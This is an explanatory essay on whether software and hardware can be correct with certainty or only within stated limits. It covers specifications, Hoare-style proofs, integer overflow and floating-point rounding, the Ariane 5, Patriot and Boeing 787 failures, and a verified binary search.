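# Can software and hardware be made to work with certainty, or only within stated limits?

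## What does it mean for a program or a chip to work?

Computer scientists and engineers judge whether a computer system works mainly by its correctness and reliability. Both depend on a specification, a statement of what the system must do, for which inputs and under which conditions. The implementation is the program or circuit meant to satisfy the specification, and it is correct if it does. Its reliability is the probability that it will not fail during a stated time under stated conditions of use.

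Engineers have several ways to compare an implementation with its specification. They can test it by running it on sample inputs. They can use formal verification to prove mathematically, usually with software that checks the proof, that a model of the system satisfies the specification. Or they can put it into service and count the failures. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare called programming "an exact science", reasoning that everything a program will do can in principle be deduced from its text. Others doubt that exactness is the right goal.

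### A dispute about arithmetic

Jessica Taylor argued in *High-precision claims may be refuted without being replaced with other high-precision claims* (posted on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, 30 January 2020) that one counterexample can refute an exact theory even if the critic has no better theory to offer. Her main example was computers. If someone claims that a circuit adds numbers, a single pair that it adds wrongly refutes the claim. She called even a computer that makes small random errors in only 0.01% of its arithmetic operations "a completely non-functioning computer" and said it would crash almost at once.

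A commenter called cousin_it disagreed, writing that "almost nothing in programming is 100% reliable" and that most things just seem to work. Hardly any program comes with a rigorous analysis of when its numbers might grow too large for the machine, and Java's standard search routine had a bug of this sort for many years. Another commenter, George3d6, discussed floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for fractions. It is imprecise in known ways, and the same code can give the same results over millions of runs. George3d6 preferred to call it "defined only in a bounded domain", meaning that its behaviour is guaranteed only for certain inputs and conditions. Libraries don't check that inputs are in the domain, because checking takes time.

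jessicata replied that if cousin_it had overflow in mind (a sum too big for the space the machine allots to it), the machine's answer is the right one. The circuit computes addition modulo N, in which the count starts again from zero on reaching N. Any other wrong sum is a hardware bug, and quality assurance ought to remove those. This did not persuade cousin_it.

### One error in ten thousand

The 0.01% claim is easy to check. Suppose each operation goes wrong with probability 0.0001, independently of the rest. The chance that *n* operations are all right is then

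0.9999ⁿ

If each operation independently has a 0.01% chance of error, the chance that 100 operations all run correctly is about 99%. That chance falls to one half at about 6,900 operations (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 6,931), which a processor doing a billion operations a second completes in about seven millionths of a second. At 100,000 operations, it is roughly 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of running for an hour without an error, the same processor would need an error probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per operation, some 36 billion times smaller than 0.01%.

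*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, distinguishes an error, a wrong value somewhere inside the system, from a failure, wrong behaviour that a user can observe. Many errors never become failures, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it, so 0.9999ⁿ underestimates the chance that the program works. If only one error in a hundred causes a failure, the halfway point moves to about 693,000 operations, which is still less than a millisecond of work. Doing every operation three times and taking the majority answer helps more, because the answer is wrong only if at least two of the three go wrong, which has a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, the machine reaches the halfway point in under a tenth of a second, assuming that the vote-counting never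 errs.

For random errors in a general-purpose processor, jessicata seems to be right, and "roughly right is good enough" is wrong. Such errors do so much damage because the chain of operations is long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under the same post, agreed that computers and proofs rest on "long sequences of precise relationships" and break when those relationships become slightly less true, but he thought this was rare in other fields. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute and misreads it once in 10,000 times will be wrong about once a week, and the next reading will correct the error.

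Even frequent errors can be harmless if the user knows which inputs cause them. Suppose a circuit adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 but can only return a number in the same range. Of the 65,536 possible pairs, 32,640 have a sum above 255, so the circuit adds incorrectly for 49.8% of its inputs. It will still always add two people's ages correctly. The earlier error rate of 0.01% was ruinous, but this much higher rate is harmless because the user can avoid the inputs that fail. Voting among three runs would not correct these errors, because the circuit would give the same wrong sum each time.

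According to the post, keeping a circuit within the domain in which it works complicates any reasoning about the program, because the rest of the program must allow for that domain. The Java bug arose because programmers forgot to take it into account.

The reply that overflow is correct addition modulo N is also a little too easy. Hoare had listed three consistent treatments of overflow: the program halts, the machine returns the largest number it has, or the count wraps round. The wrapped sum is "right" only if somebody has chosen the third. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains, following the philosopher Raymond Turner, people revise a description that fails to match the system, but they repair a system that fails to match its specification. Someone who waits to see what a chip does and then calls that the specification will find every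 chip correct. jessicata made much the same point against another commenter, saying that a theory trimmed to cover 99% of cases after counterexamples have turned up is a different theory. The reply does hold for ordinary processors, since manufacturers publish the wrap-round rule in advance. An appeal to a "bounded domain" should be tested the same way, by checking whether anyone stated the bounds beforehand.

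### Correct with respect to what?

A program from Hoare's paper is small enough to show how the terms fit together. It divides a whole number *x* by another, *y*, by repeated subtraction:

`r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)`

With *x* = 17 and *y* = 5, *r* goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while *q* counts to 3. Since *r* is then less than 5, the program stops, with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The line of code is the implementation, and the specification is that *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* is less than *y*.

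Hoare proved in twelve lines that whenever the division program stops, both conditions hold. He did not prove that it always stops, and with *y* = 0 it subtracts zero for ever. Guaranteeing an answer therefore requires a precondition, a condition that must be true before the code runs for the guarantee to apply. Here it is *y* > 0. Hoare wrote such guarantees as P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. The division program's bounded domain is the set of input pairs with *y* > 0 that are small enough for the machine to store.

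Now suppose that a programmer types *y* < *r* in place of *y* ≤ *r*. Dividing 17 by 5 still works. Dividing 15 by 5 gives quotient 2 and remainder 5, which breaks the rule that the remainder must be less than the divisor. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016), in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, have a name for the set of inputs on which a program does satisfy its specification: the competence domain. Write S for the set of input–output pairs that the specification allows and F for the set of pairs that the program produces. The competence domain is the set of inputs that occur in S ∩ F, and the program is correct exactly when

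dom(S ∩ F) = dom(S)

The mistyped program is incorrect because its competence domain leaves out every case in which *x* is a non-zero multiple of *y*. If the specification requires only that *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, and no longer that *r* be less than *y*, the unchanged program is correct. For example, when *x* is 15 and *y* is 5, it gives *q* = 2 and *r* = 5, which is allowed because 15 = 5 + 5 × 2. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so calling a program correct is incomplete without naming the specification.

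A program can be correct, in the sense that it meets its specification, and still be useless. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program for factoring a number C, with the specification that it return A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, runs it on 14 hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. Avizienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, because the system does what its specification says but not what its user needs. Smith found the word "correctness" so misleading that he wanted computer scientists to replace it with "relative consistency".

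### Faults and how often they matter

The mistyped sign is a design fault, a mistake in a program or circuit design that is present in every copy. It will make every machine get 15 divided by 5 wrong every time. A physical fault is a defect or disturbance in one particular device. Suppose a stray particle flips one binary digit during the division of 17 by 5, changing *r* from 7 to 3. The program then stops early with quotient 2 and remainder 3. It contains no mistake, and a second run will probably give the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing drew a similar distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning, in which the machine fails to carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out but still does not accomplish the task.

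Chips suffer from both. Avizienis and colleagues report that manufacturers discover some microprocessor design faults only after production has begun, list them as "errata", and typically keep finding more for as long as the processor is in use. So quality assurance finds some hardware bugs before sale and others years later, and in the meantime people use the chips, mostly without trouble. This contradicts the LessWrong reply's claim that quality assurance simply gets rid of hardware bugs.

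Whether a faulty program runs mostly without trouble depends on its operational profile, meaning the inputs it receives in use and how often it receives each. If a calendar uses the mistyped division program only to divide the length of a year by seven, the design fault never shows, because neither 365 nor 366 is a multiple of 7. If an egg-packing plant uses the same program to divide each day's eggs into boxes of twelve, it fails whenever the count is a multiple of 12. That is about one day in twelve if the counts are spread evenly, and the chance of ten good days in a row is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42%.

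The 0.9999ⁿ formula applies here too, with a different number. A design fault causes failures on the same inputs every time, but when the inputs arrive at random, the failures look random too and follow the same arithmetic. Here, though, the failure rate depends on both the program and how it is used. The packing plant could bring the rate to zero by handling exact multiples separately, but no such remedy exists for a processor that errs at random.

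The textbook definition of reliability is probabilistic in this way. Krishnan's lecture slides, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2003), define it as the probability that a system survives from time 0 to *t*. Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) instead defines reliability as correctness combined with robustness, or more simply as the absence of bugs. If the calendar never fails, it is perfectly reliable by the probabilistic definition, though incorrect, but still unreliable by Meyer's. Diallo and colleagues think that most products need only adequate reliability, with the required level depending on how critical the application is.

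### Three meanings of "certain"

Some of the disagreement about whether computers can work with certainty comes from the word "certainty" itself.

A mathematician may take certainty to mean logical proof. Given the axioms, the theorem about the division program is beyond doubt, even if a computer running the program fails. But the theorem is about a model, and Hoare stated that the result need not hold unless the program runs on an implementation that satisfies the axioms. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be assumed correct for the proof to apply, typically including the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the runtime software and the behaviour of the hardware. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in a 2020 column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".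 Smith gives the example of the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which indicated a large Soviet attack on 5 October 1960 because the moon had risen and was reflecting its radar signals. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that there would have been no reason to expect a proof to reveal the problem, because the designers' model left out the moon.

Someone using a particular laptop has a different question: will this machine divide 17 by 5 correctly now? They can be practically certain that it will, just as they can be certain that a chair will hold them. That certainty rests on physical evidence, including how the maker built and tested the device and how it has behaved so far. Hoare also conceded that even after someone has proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability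 of the electronics". Practical certainty also depends on conditions that people seldom write down. Smith asks what a complete specification for a refrigerator would look like, given that a customer might run it upside down, put a working toaster inside it or unplug it. An individual device can also give wrong results without warning, as some defective processor cores do.

An engineer responsible for a fleet of aircraft may instead mean that the failure rate is very low, measured over many devices and many hours. The lecture notes *Dependability foundations* give the example of avionics, where designers adopted a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, conventionally per hour of flight. Evidence is needed to show that a system meets such a target, and the target itself can be too ambitious. Avizienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault. Their example is a planned American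 air traffic control system that was originally allowed only three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed this limit to five minutes, and the failed development wasted $1.5 billion.

None of these assurances implies the others. The calendar has a flawless record even though its program is provably wrong, and a program that has been proved correct may still fail often on a failing chip. The LessWrong commenters moved between all three. One can prove that a circuit design for an adder computes addition modulo N. Whether quality assurance removes the remaining bugs is a question about real chips, and nobody in the thread offered a count. Cousin_it's "almost nothing" is a claim about rates, also made without figures.

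## Is computer arithmetic right, or only right within limits?

Published standards define what results a program can rely on when it adds two whole numbers or divides two fractions. Arithmetic is therefore a good test of whether "it works in a bounded domain" is a real promise or just an excuse for mistakes.

### Whole numbers that run out of room

A processor stores a whole number in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), usually 32 or 64. 32-bit numbers have 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different patterns. An unsigned integer uses them all for numbers from 0 upwards, while a signed integer uses half of them for negative numbers, giving a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If a sum falls outside the range, the adding circuit keeps the lowest 32 bits and drops the rest, so the answer is off by 4,294,967,296. With signed integers, 2,000,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 gives −794,967,296.

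This is the addition modulo N that jessicata called the right answer. In the programming language C, though, a programmer can count on it only for unsigned integers. The C standard guarantees that adding 1 to the largest of those gives zero, according to a manual from the free-software project GNU. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the language's rules don't limit what the compiler may do. The program may crash, overwrite memory or continue with a wrong number, and these faults can begin even before the overflow.

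*Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) traces C's rule that signed overflow is undefined to the computers of fifty years ago. Those machines stored negative numbers in different ways, and C's designers wanted every addition to translate into a single machine instruction on each of them. Today's processors all store negative numbers the same way, so that reason no longer applies, but compiler writers now value the rule because a compiler that ignores overflow can simplify programs. It can replace `a + b > a` with `b > 0` and, in an example from GNU's C manual, treat `i < i + 1` as always true. That comparison is true for every whole number in mathematics, but with 32-bit numbers that wrap round it is false for exactly one value, 2,147,483,647, because adding 1 gives −2,147,483,648.

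Programmers write comparisons like these to catch overflow, but the compiler then deletes the check. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* describes a test of 12 C and C++ compilers on six checks that rely on undefined behaviour. Even a 2001 version of the compiler GCC removed `x + 100 < x`, and several compilers exploited undefined behaviour with optimisation supposedly switched off. The researchers also built a tool that finds such code, and developers confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs it found. Some programmers complained that the optimisations "make no sense". Compiler writers answered that the programs were broken, and they are right under a strict reading of the standard.

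A compiler that ignores overflow can produce a more accurate answer. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives the example of `(i * 2000) / 1000` with *i* = 1,073,742. If the multiplication wraps round, the result is −2,147,483. If the compiler shortens the expression to `i * 2`, the result is 2,147,484, which is mathematically correct. A programmer who reads only the source code cannot tell which result the program will produce.

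Other languages define what happens when a signed integer overflows, but their approaches have drawbacks. Java makes signed integers wrap, so a program gets the same wrong answer on every machine, but without warning. Ada checks for overflow and raises an exception, which takes a little time at each operation and requires the programmer to decide what the program should do next. Python gives a whole number as many digits as it needs, which makes arithmetic slower, and a big enough number will exhaust the memory. C programmers who use GCC can choose between `-fwrapv`, which makes signed integers wrap, and `-ftrapv`, which ends the program on overflow unless it contains code to handle the signal.

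C's decision to leave signed overflow undefined is usually defended on grounds of speed. In one kind of loop, a rewrite that is legal only because overflow is undefined makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors. To measure the effect on whole programs, Popescu and Lopes altered the LLVM compiler so that they could switch off 18 separate ways of exploiting undefined behaviour. They compiled 24 programs, totalling 7.3 million lines of code, and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM machines. Exploiting undefined behaviour made the programs only minimally faster overall, and small improvements to the compiler could often recover any speed lost without it. This seems to remove most of the case for leaving signed overflow undefined, though they made overflow wrap and did not measure how much trapping every overflow, which needs extra checks, would slow programs down.

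### Fractions and the exact result, rounded

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits as well as a limited range. The usual 64-bit format, called a double, stores the fraction in 52 bits, as the table of formats in *Rounding of Floating Point Intervals* (1994) shows. An implied leading 1 brings this to 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. Some numbers, such as 3 and 0.5, fit exactly, but one tenth does not because its binary expansion never ends.

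Nearly all processors follow a standard called IEEE 754. Under it, each basic operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root) must return the exact result, correctly rounded. Normally that means the nearest double, and if two are equally near, the one whose last bit is 0. Writing ⊕ for the machine's addition,

a ⊕ b = (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶

The same bound holds for the other operations, unless the result is too large for the format or so close to zero that it loses digits. The specification permits only one sum for any two doubles, and a processor that returns a different one is faulty. Intel's Pentium was faulty in this way for some divisions.

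A long calculation has no such guarantee. Adding up *n* + 1 numbers takes *n* additions, each with its own rounding error, and the total error can reach about *n* × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of the numbers' absolute values.

Suppose a program starts with 10¹⁶ and adds 1 to it a thousand times. Doubles between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ are 2 apart, and 10¹⁶ lies in this range, so the exact sum 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two doubles. The tie rule rounds it back to 10¹⁶. The same happens at every step, so the final answer is too small by 1,000. If the program adds the ones together first, it gets exactly 1,000, and adding that to 10¹⁶ gives the exact total because 10¹⁶ + 1,000 is itself a double.

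Every addition obeyed the standard in both cases. In the bad order, each addition was wrong by about one part in 10¹⁶, just inside the permitted limit. The errors were all in the same direction, so they added up to 1,000, close to the worst case of about 1,110. Whether this matters depends on what the program does next. The total is wrong by only one part in 10¹³, which is more accurate than almost any physical measurement. But if the program subtracts 10¹⁶ to find how much it added, it gets 0 instead of 1,000. *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* (2021) gives a shorter example: (1 + *x*) − *x* comes out as 0 for large *x*, and choosing a higher precision only moves the problem to larger numbers.

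Unlike jessicata's computer, which makes random errors, this machine is working correctly, even though all thousand additions were inexact. A rounding error stays tiny unless the calculation magnifies it, whereas a random error can change any digit of any number, including one that determines which instruction the program runs next.

### The middle of an interval

Even a calculation as simple as finding the number halfway between *a* and *b* can go wrong on a computer. Goualard's *How do you compute the midpoint of an interval?* reviews several versions from well-known C and C++ packages for interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It analyses how they can fail and picks out two that avoid the common pitfalls.

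The obvious formula for the midpoint of *a* and *b*, (*a* + *b*)/2, fails if the sum is too big. The largest double is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so with *a* = 10³⁰⁸ and *b* = 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸ the sum becomes infinity, and halving it still gives infinity. (Java's search bug came from the same formula applied to whole numbers.) Halving first, *a*/2 + *b*/2, avoids this but can fail for very small numbers. If *a* and *b* are both the smallest positive double, each half rounds to 0, so the computed midpoint is 0, which lies outside the interval.

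When suggesting a midpoint function for Python, the programmer scoder (2019) quoted a formula that Goualard had proposed, (*a* − *a*/2) + *b*/2. It comes with four special cases for equal, opposite and infinite endpoints. C++ now has its own midpoint function. According to an openSUSE manual page, it never overflows and performs at most one inexact operation on floating-point numbers.

A formula proved correct for one kind of computer arithmetic can fail in another. Boldo had proved that a short program, which chooses between the two simple formulas according to the size of its input, always returns the correctly rounded average of two doubles. In *A Formally-Proved Algorithm to Compute the Correct Average of Decimal Floating-Point Numbers*, Boldo, Faissole and Tourneur turned to the decimal arithmetic that some processors offer and found a counterexample to every simple formula they tried.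 With four decimal digits, the average of 3001 × 10¹⁰ and 1000 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly above 1500.5 × 10¹⁰ and should round up to 1501 × 10¹⁰. The obvious formula, which adds the numbers and halves the sum, loses the small number in the addition and returns 1500 × 10¹⁰. The earlier proof is still sound, but it covers only binary numbers, so they had to design a new algorithm, which they proved correct for any even base.

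Infinite endpoints are also awkward because mathematics does not define the midpoint of an interval such as 5 to infinity. An implementation can therefore be correct or incorrect on such inputs only once somebody has picked a rule. Goualard's version returns the largest finite double. When a standards group voted on its own rule for midpoints, Guillaume, in *I vote NO on Motion M0032.02 Midpoint*, accepted arbitrary values for infinite intervals but objected that the text was too complicated.

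### Does the same program give the same answer elsewhere?

George3d6 said in the LessWrong thread that the same floating-point code can give the same results over millions of runs. That is true of one compiled program on one healthy processor, if it does its additions in a fixed order. It is often false on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most machine learning. A GPU splits a sum among many threads that run in an unpredictable order, and a different order can change the total, as the 10¹⁶ example showed. *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025) warns that a simple program that gives identical results on every run on a single CPU thread will not do so on a GPU if it sums lists of floating-point numbers.

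*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes the training of a language model that outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. Determinism means getting the same answer every time on the same machine with the same software, and most machine-learning frameworks offer a mode for it. Reproducibility means getting the same bits on different hardware, which the deterministic mode does not provide. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, no routine in its neural-network library cuDNN guarantees identical bits across architectures.

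Results depend on how a chip rounds as well as on the order of addition. The matrix units in NVIDIA's chips cut digits off during their internal sums where IEEE 754 would round to nearest, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), and the details vary between chip generations. Even when a program specifies ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which has 23-bit fractions, the chip may round the inputs to 10-bit fractions unless this feature is switched off. So the IEEE guarantee for single operations does not cover all of a modern chip's floating-point arithmetic.

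These differences are usually in the last digits, but they can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) concerns image generators that produce different pictures from the same random seed, depending on the batch in which the GPU processes the request. It also cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in a neural network's starting values can lead to a very different network after training.

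Different machines can still be made to produce exactly the same results, but it takes extra work. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that rewrites common machine-learning operations so that every chip performs their steps in the same order. *OPEN-1B* comes with software that lets an auditor replay any step of the model's pretraining on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips or ordinary processors. Using integers also works, because their sums come out the same in any order if they fit in the available bits or wrap around on overflow. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, converting a network to 8-bit integers made its results the same whichever code path the software chose.

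George3d6's claim is therefore true of programs that fix the order of operations, but false of much machine-learning software. A reproducible result can still be inaccurate. A program that adds a thousand ones to 10¹⁶, one at a time, will give the same total on every IEEE machine, but that total will be 1,000 too small.

### When use leaves the domain

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that the rocket's guidance system shared with the older Ariane 4. The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number had always stayed well within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the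 number exceeded the limit.

The engineers had known that conversions of this kind could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, so nobody tested the system against it. The Board thought that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem.

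The program detected the overflow, which occurred in a calculation that had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It then shut its processor down, as its specification required, because the designers had assumed that any such error would be a random hardware failure and that the backup could take over. The backup ran the same software and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. A second copy does not protect against a design fault, just as voting did not help the adder that could not count past 255. The main computer treated the diagnostic data it now received as flight data and turned the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

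The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into a fraction with only 24 bits of precision. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, puts the resulting error at 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The error was less than one part in a million of the elapsed time, but a Scud missile flies at about five times the speed of sound, so after 100 hours the radar was searching 687 metres from the right place. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

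The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the radar's search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses its target at 50%, the limit was about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit from the data. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because they presumed that nobody would run the system long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer would have reset the error to zero in about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

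Laboratory testing revealed the limit in the Boeing 787. A directive in the Federal Register (2015) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, explains that a counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. If an airline had powered up the four main units at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The directive does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second overflows after 248.55 days, which fits the 248-day figure. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this requirement with a software update.

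### How many conditions does one line have?

Each of those failures came from one forgotten limit. In *On the Unreliability of Programs*, the writer Gwern lists the ways that `x+x==2*x`, a line of code that seems certain to work, might fail.

Arithmetic is one of the smaller worries. With floating-point numbers, both sides of the line round the same exact value, 2*x*, so they agree for every number, contrary to Gwern's suggestion that the line will usually be false for very large or very small values. The only exception is NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0), which by rule does not equal anything, even itself. Integers that wrap are also safe, because both sides wrap to the same value. Signed integers in C remain a problem, because an overflow removes every guarantee.

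Most of the other items concern what the symbols mean or what else is happening in the machine. In JavaScript, if *x* is the text "1", then `x + x` is "11" while `2*x` is 2. In C, *x* might be an abbreviation for `1+1`, so `x + x` expands to `1+1+1+1`, or 4, and `2*x` expands to `2*1+1`, or 3. One *x* might be a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Another part of the program might change *x* halfway through the comparison, or the computer might be running an old version of the code. Gwern's website software crashed now and then for several years, in old and apparently correct code, because of a bad memory chip.

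Gwern infers that even the simplest-looking code cannot be reliable to one error in trillions. That seems fair for a line from an unknown program on an unknown machine. But much of the list no longer applies once someone specifies the language and states that *x* is an ordinary number that nothing else can change. A compiler can check some of these preconditions automatically, but no statement about the program can rule out the bad memory chip.

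### An honest limit or an excuse?

Nobody could write down everything on Gwern's list for every line of code, so leaving something out does not by itself make a specification dishonest. When someone defends a system by saying that it works in a bounded domain, it helps to ask whether anyone stated the limit beforehand, whether a user or a program can check it, whether anything enforces it, and whether real use stays inside it.

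| | Stated beforehand? | Can it be checked? | Enforced? | Did use stay inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed addition in C | Yes, in the standard | Yes, before adding | Not by default | Often not |
| Ariane 5 conversion | Not in the specification | Yes, by simulation | Only by shutting down | No |
| Patriot clock | Only as "very long run times" | Not without a number | No | No |
| Boeing 787 counter, before the 2015 directive | No | Yes, from hours of power | Only by shutting down | The directive reports no in-flight loss |
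| Boeing 787 counter, under the 2015 directive | Yes, 120 days | Yes, by calendar | By regulation | With a margin of 128 days if airlines complied |

A stated limit is not enough by itself. The C standard explicitly leaves signed overflow undefined, and programmers can safely check for it, for instance by testing whether *a* is greater than 2,147,483,647 − *b* before adding a positive *b*. Yet the 161 bugs show that experienced programmers repeatedly exceed the limit. In practice, the rule helps compiler writers defend their choices more than it protects people who use the programs.

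Ariane 4 flew safely with the same conversion because its trajectory kept the number within the limit. The lack of a stated limit became dangerous only when another project reused the software. To prevent this, the Inquiry Board wanted a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It believed that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

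Enforcing limits can also make things worse. Both the Ariane software and the 787's control units responded to an overflow by shutting down. That is a sensible response to a random fault in one unit, but it is disastrous when every unit has the same design fault. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

The Patriot is the clearest case of a design limit being used as an excuse. Its designers meant it to run for only a few hours, but the army had put its missile batteries in permanent positions, had data to calculate a time limit, and never gave the crews a figure they could follow.

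George3d6 defended libraries that do not check their inputs on the grounds that checking takes time. This can be a good reason when the caller has already checked them or when a wrong answer would do little harm. The Ariane engineers left three of their seven variables unprotected for the same reason.

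## What does a proof about a program establish?

A library that doesn't check its inputs relies on its callers to pass only inputs in its domain. Testing can show that some calls do this, but formal verification can show that every call in a program does, before anyone runs it, which makes it safe to leave out the check. Hoare's proof of the division program took twelve lines, but people need software to help write and check much longer proofs.

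### From a program to a theorem

A proof is about a mathematical object, so proving something about a program starts with a model of the programming language or the processor. The model gives a rule for how each instruction changes the contents of memory. For Java's 32-bit addition, the rule is that a sum outside the range wraps round.

The specification comes next and consists of a precondition and a condition that must hold when the program finishes. A verification tool then generates proof obligations from the program. These are logical formulas that together imply that the program meets the specification. For an assignment such as `r := r − y`, the tool works backwards using one of Hoare's rules. If *r* must not be negative afterwards, *r* − *y* must not be negative beforehand. This is easy to prove in the division program because the loop continues only while *y* ≤ *r*.

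Loops are harder, because the tool can't determine in advance how many times the program will go round. Somebody has to find a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. It will then still be true when the loop ends, however many passes that takes. The programming language Dafny comes with a verifier that hands most proof obligations to an automatic solver, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that users often have to write the invariants themselves, which takes more logic than most software developers have learned.

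Once somebody has written a proof of the obligations, a proof checker checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be a small program, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

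An extreme case is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 11 days for the proof checker Lean. Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines, because Lean checked the steps. That left two things to check: that the proof assumed nothing improper and that it proved the right theorem. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that its conclusion matches the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That statement is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had over 350 years to agree on what it means. A program's specification is usually longer, and far fewer people have looked at it.

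### Binary search, with and without a limit

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the key. For an array *a* with *n* elements, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, the program is:

```
low := 0; high := n − 1
while low ≤ high do
    mid := (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] < key then low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key then high := mid − 1
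    else return mid
return "absent"
```

The division rounds down. The precondition is that the array is in ascending order. The specification requires that if the program returns a position, the key is at that position, and that if it returns "absent", the key is nowhere in the array.

A suitable invariant is that every element before position *low* is smaller than the key and every element after position *high* is larger. It holds at the start because there are no elements before position 0 or after position *n* − 1. If it holds at the start of a pass and *a*[*mid*] is smaller than the key, everything before *mid* is also smaller because the array is in order, so the program can set *low* to *mid* + 1 without breaking the invariant. Similarly, if *a*[*mid*] is larger, the program can set *high* to *mid* − 1. If the loop ends without finding the key, *low* is greater than *high*, so every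 position lies before *low* or after *high*, and the key is absent. The loop must end because each pass that doesn't find the key makes *high* − *low* smaller.

This would complete the proof if the machine's integers had no upper limit. With 32-bit integers there is one more obligation, which is that *low* + *high* must never exceed 2³¹ − 1. Inside the loop, *low* ≤ *high* ≤ *n* − 1, so

low + high ≤ 2(n − 1)

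If *n* is at most 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824), the right-hand side is at most 2³¹ − 2, which just fits. The program is therefore provably safe for arrays of up to 2³⁰ elements.

With one more element, 2³⁰ + 1 in all, the search can fail. Suppose the key is larger than every element except the last. The search keeps moving right until *low* and *high* both equal 2³⁰. Their sum, 2³¹, wraps round to −2³¹, half of which is −1,073,741,824, and Java raises an error because no array has a negative position. If the elements all differ and each is searched for in turn, only the last search fails. In an array of 1.6 billion elements, half the searches fail, because the sum overflows on the second pass for every key in the upper half.

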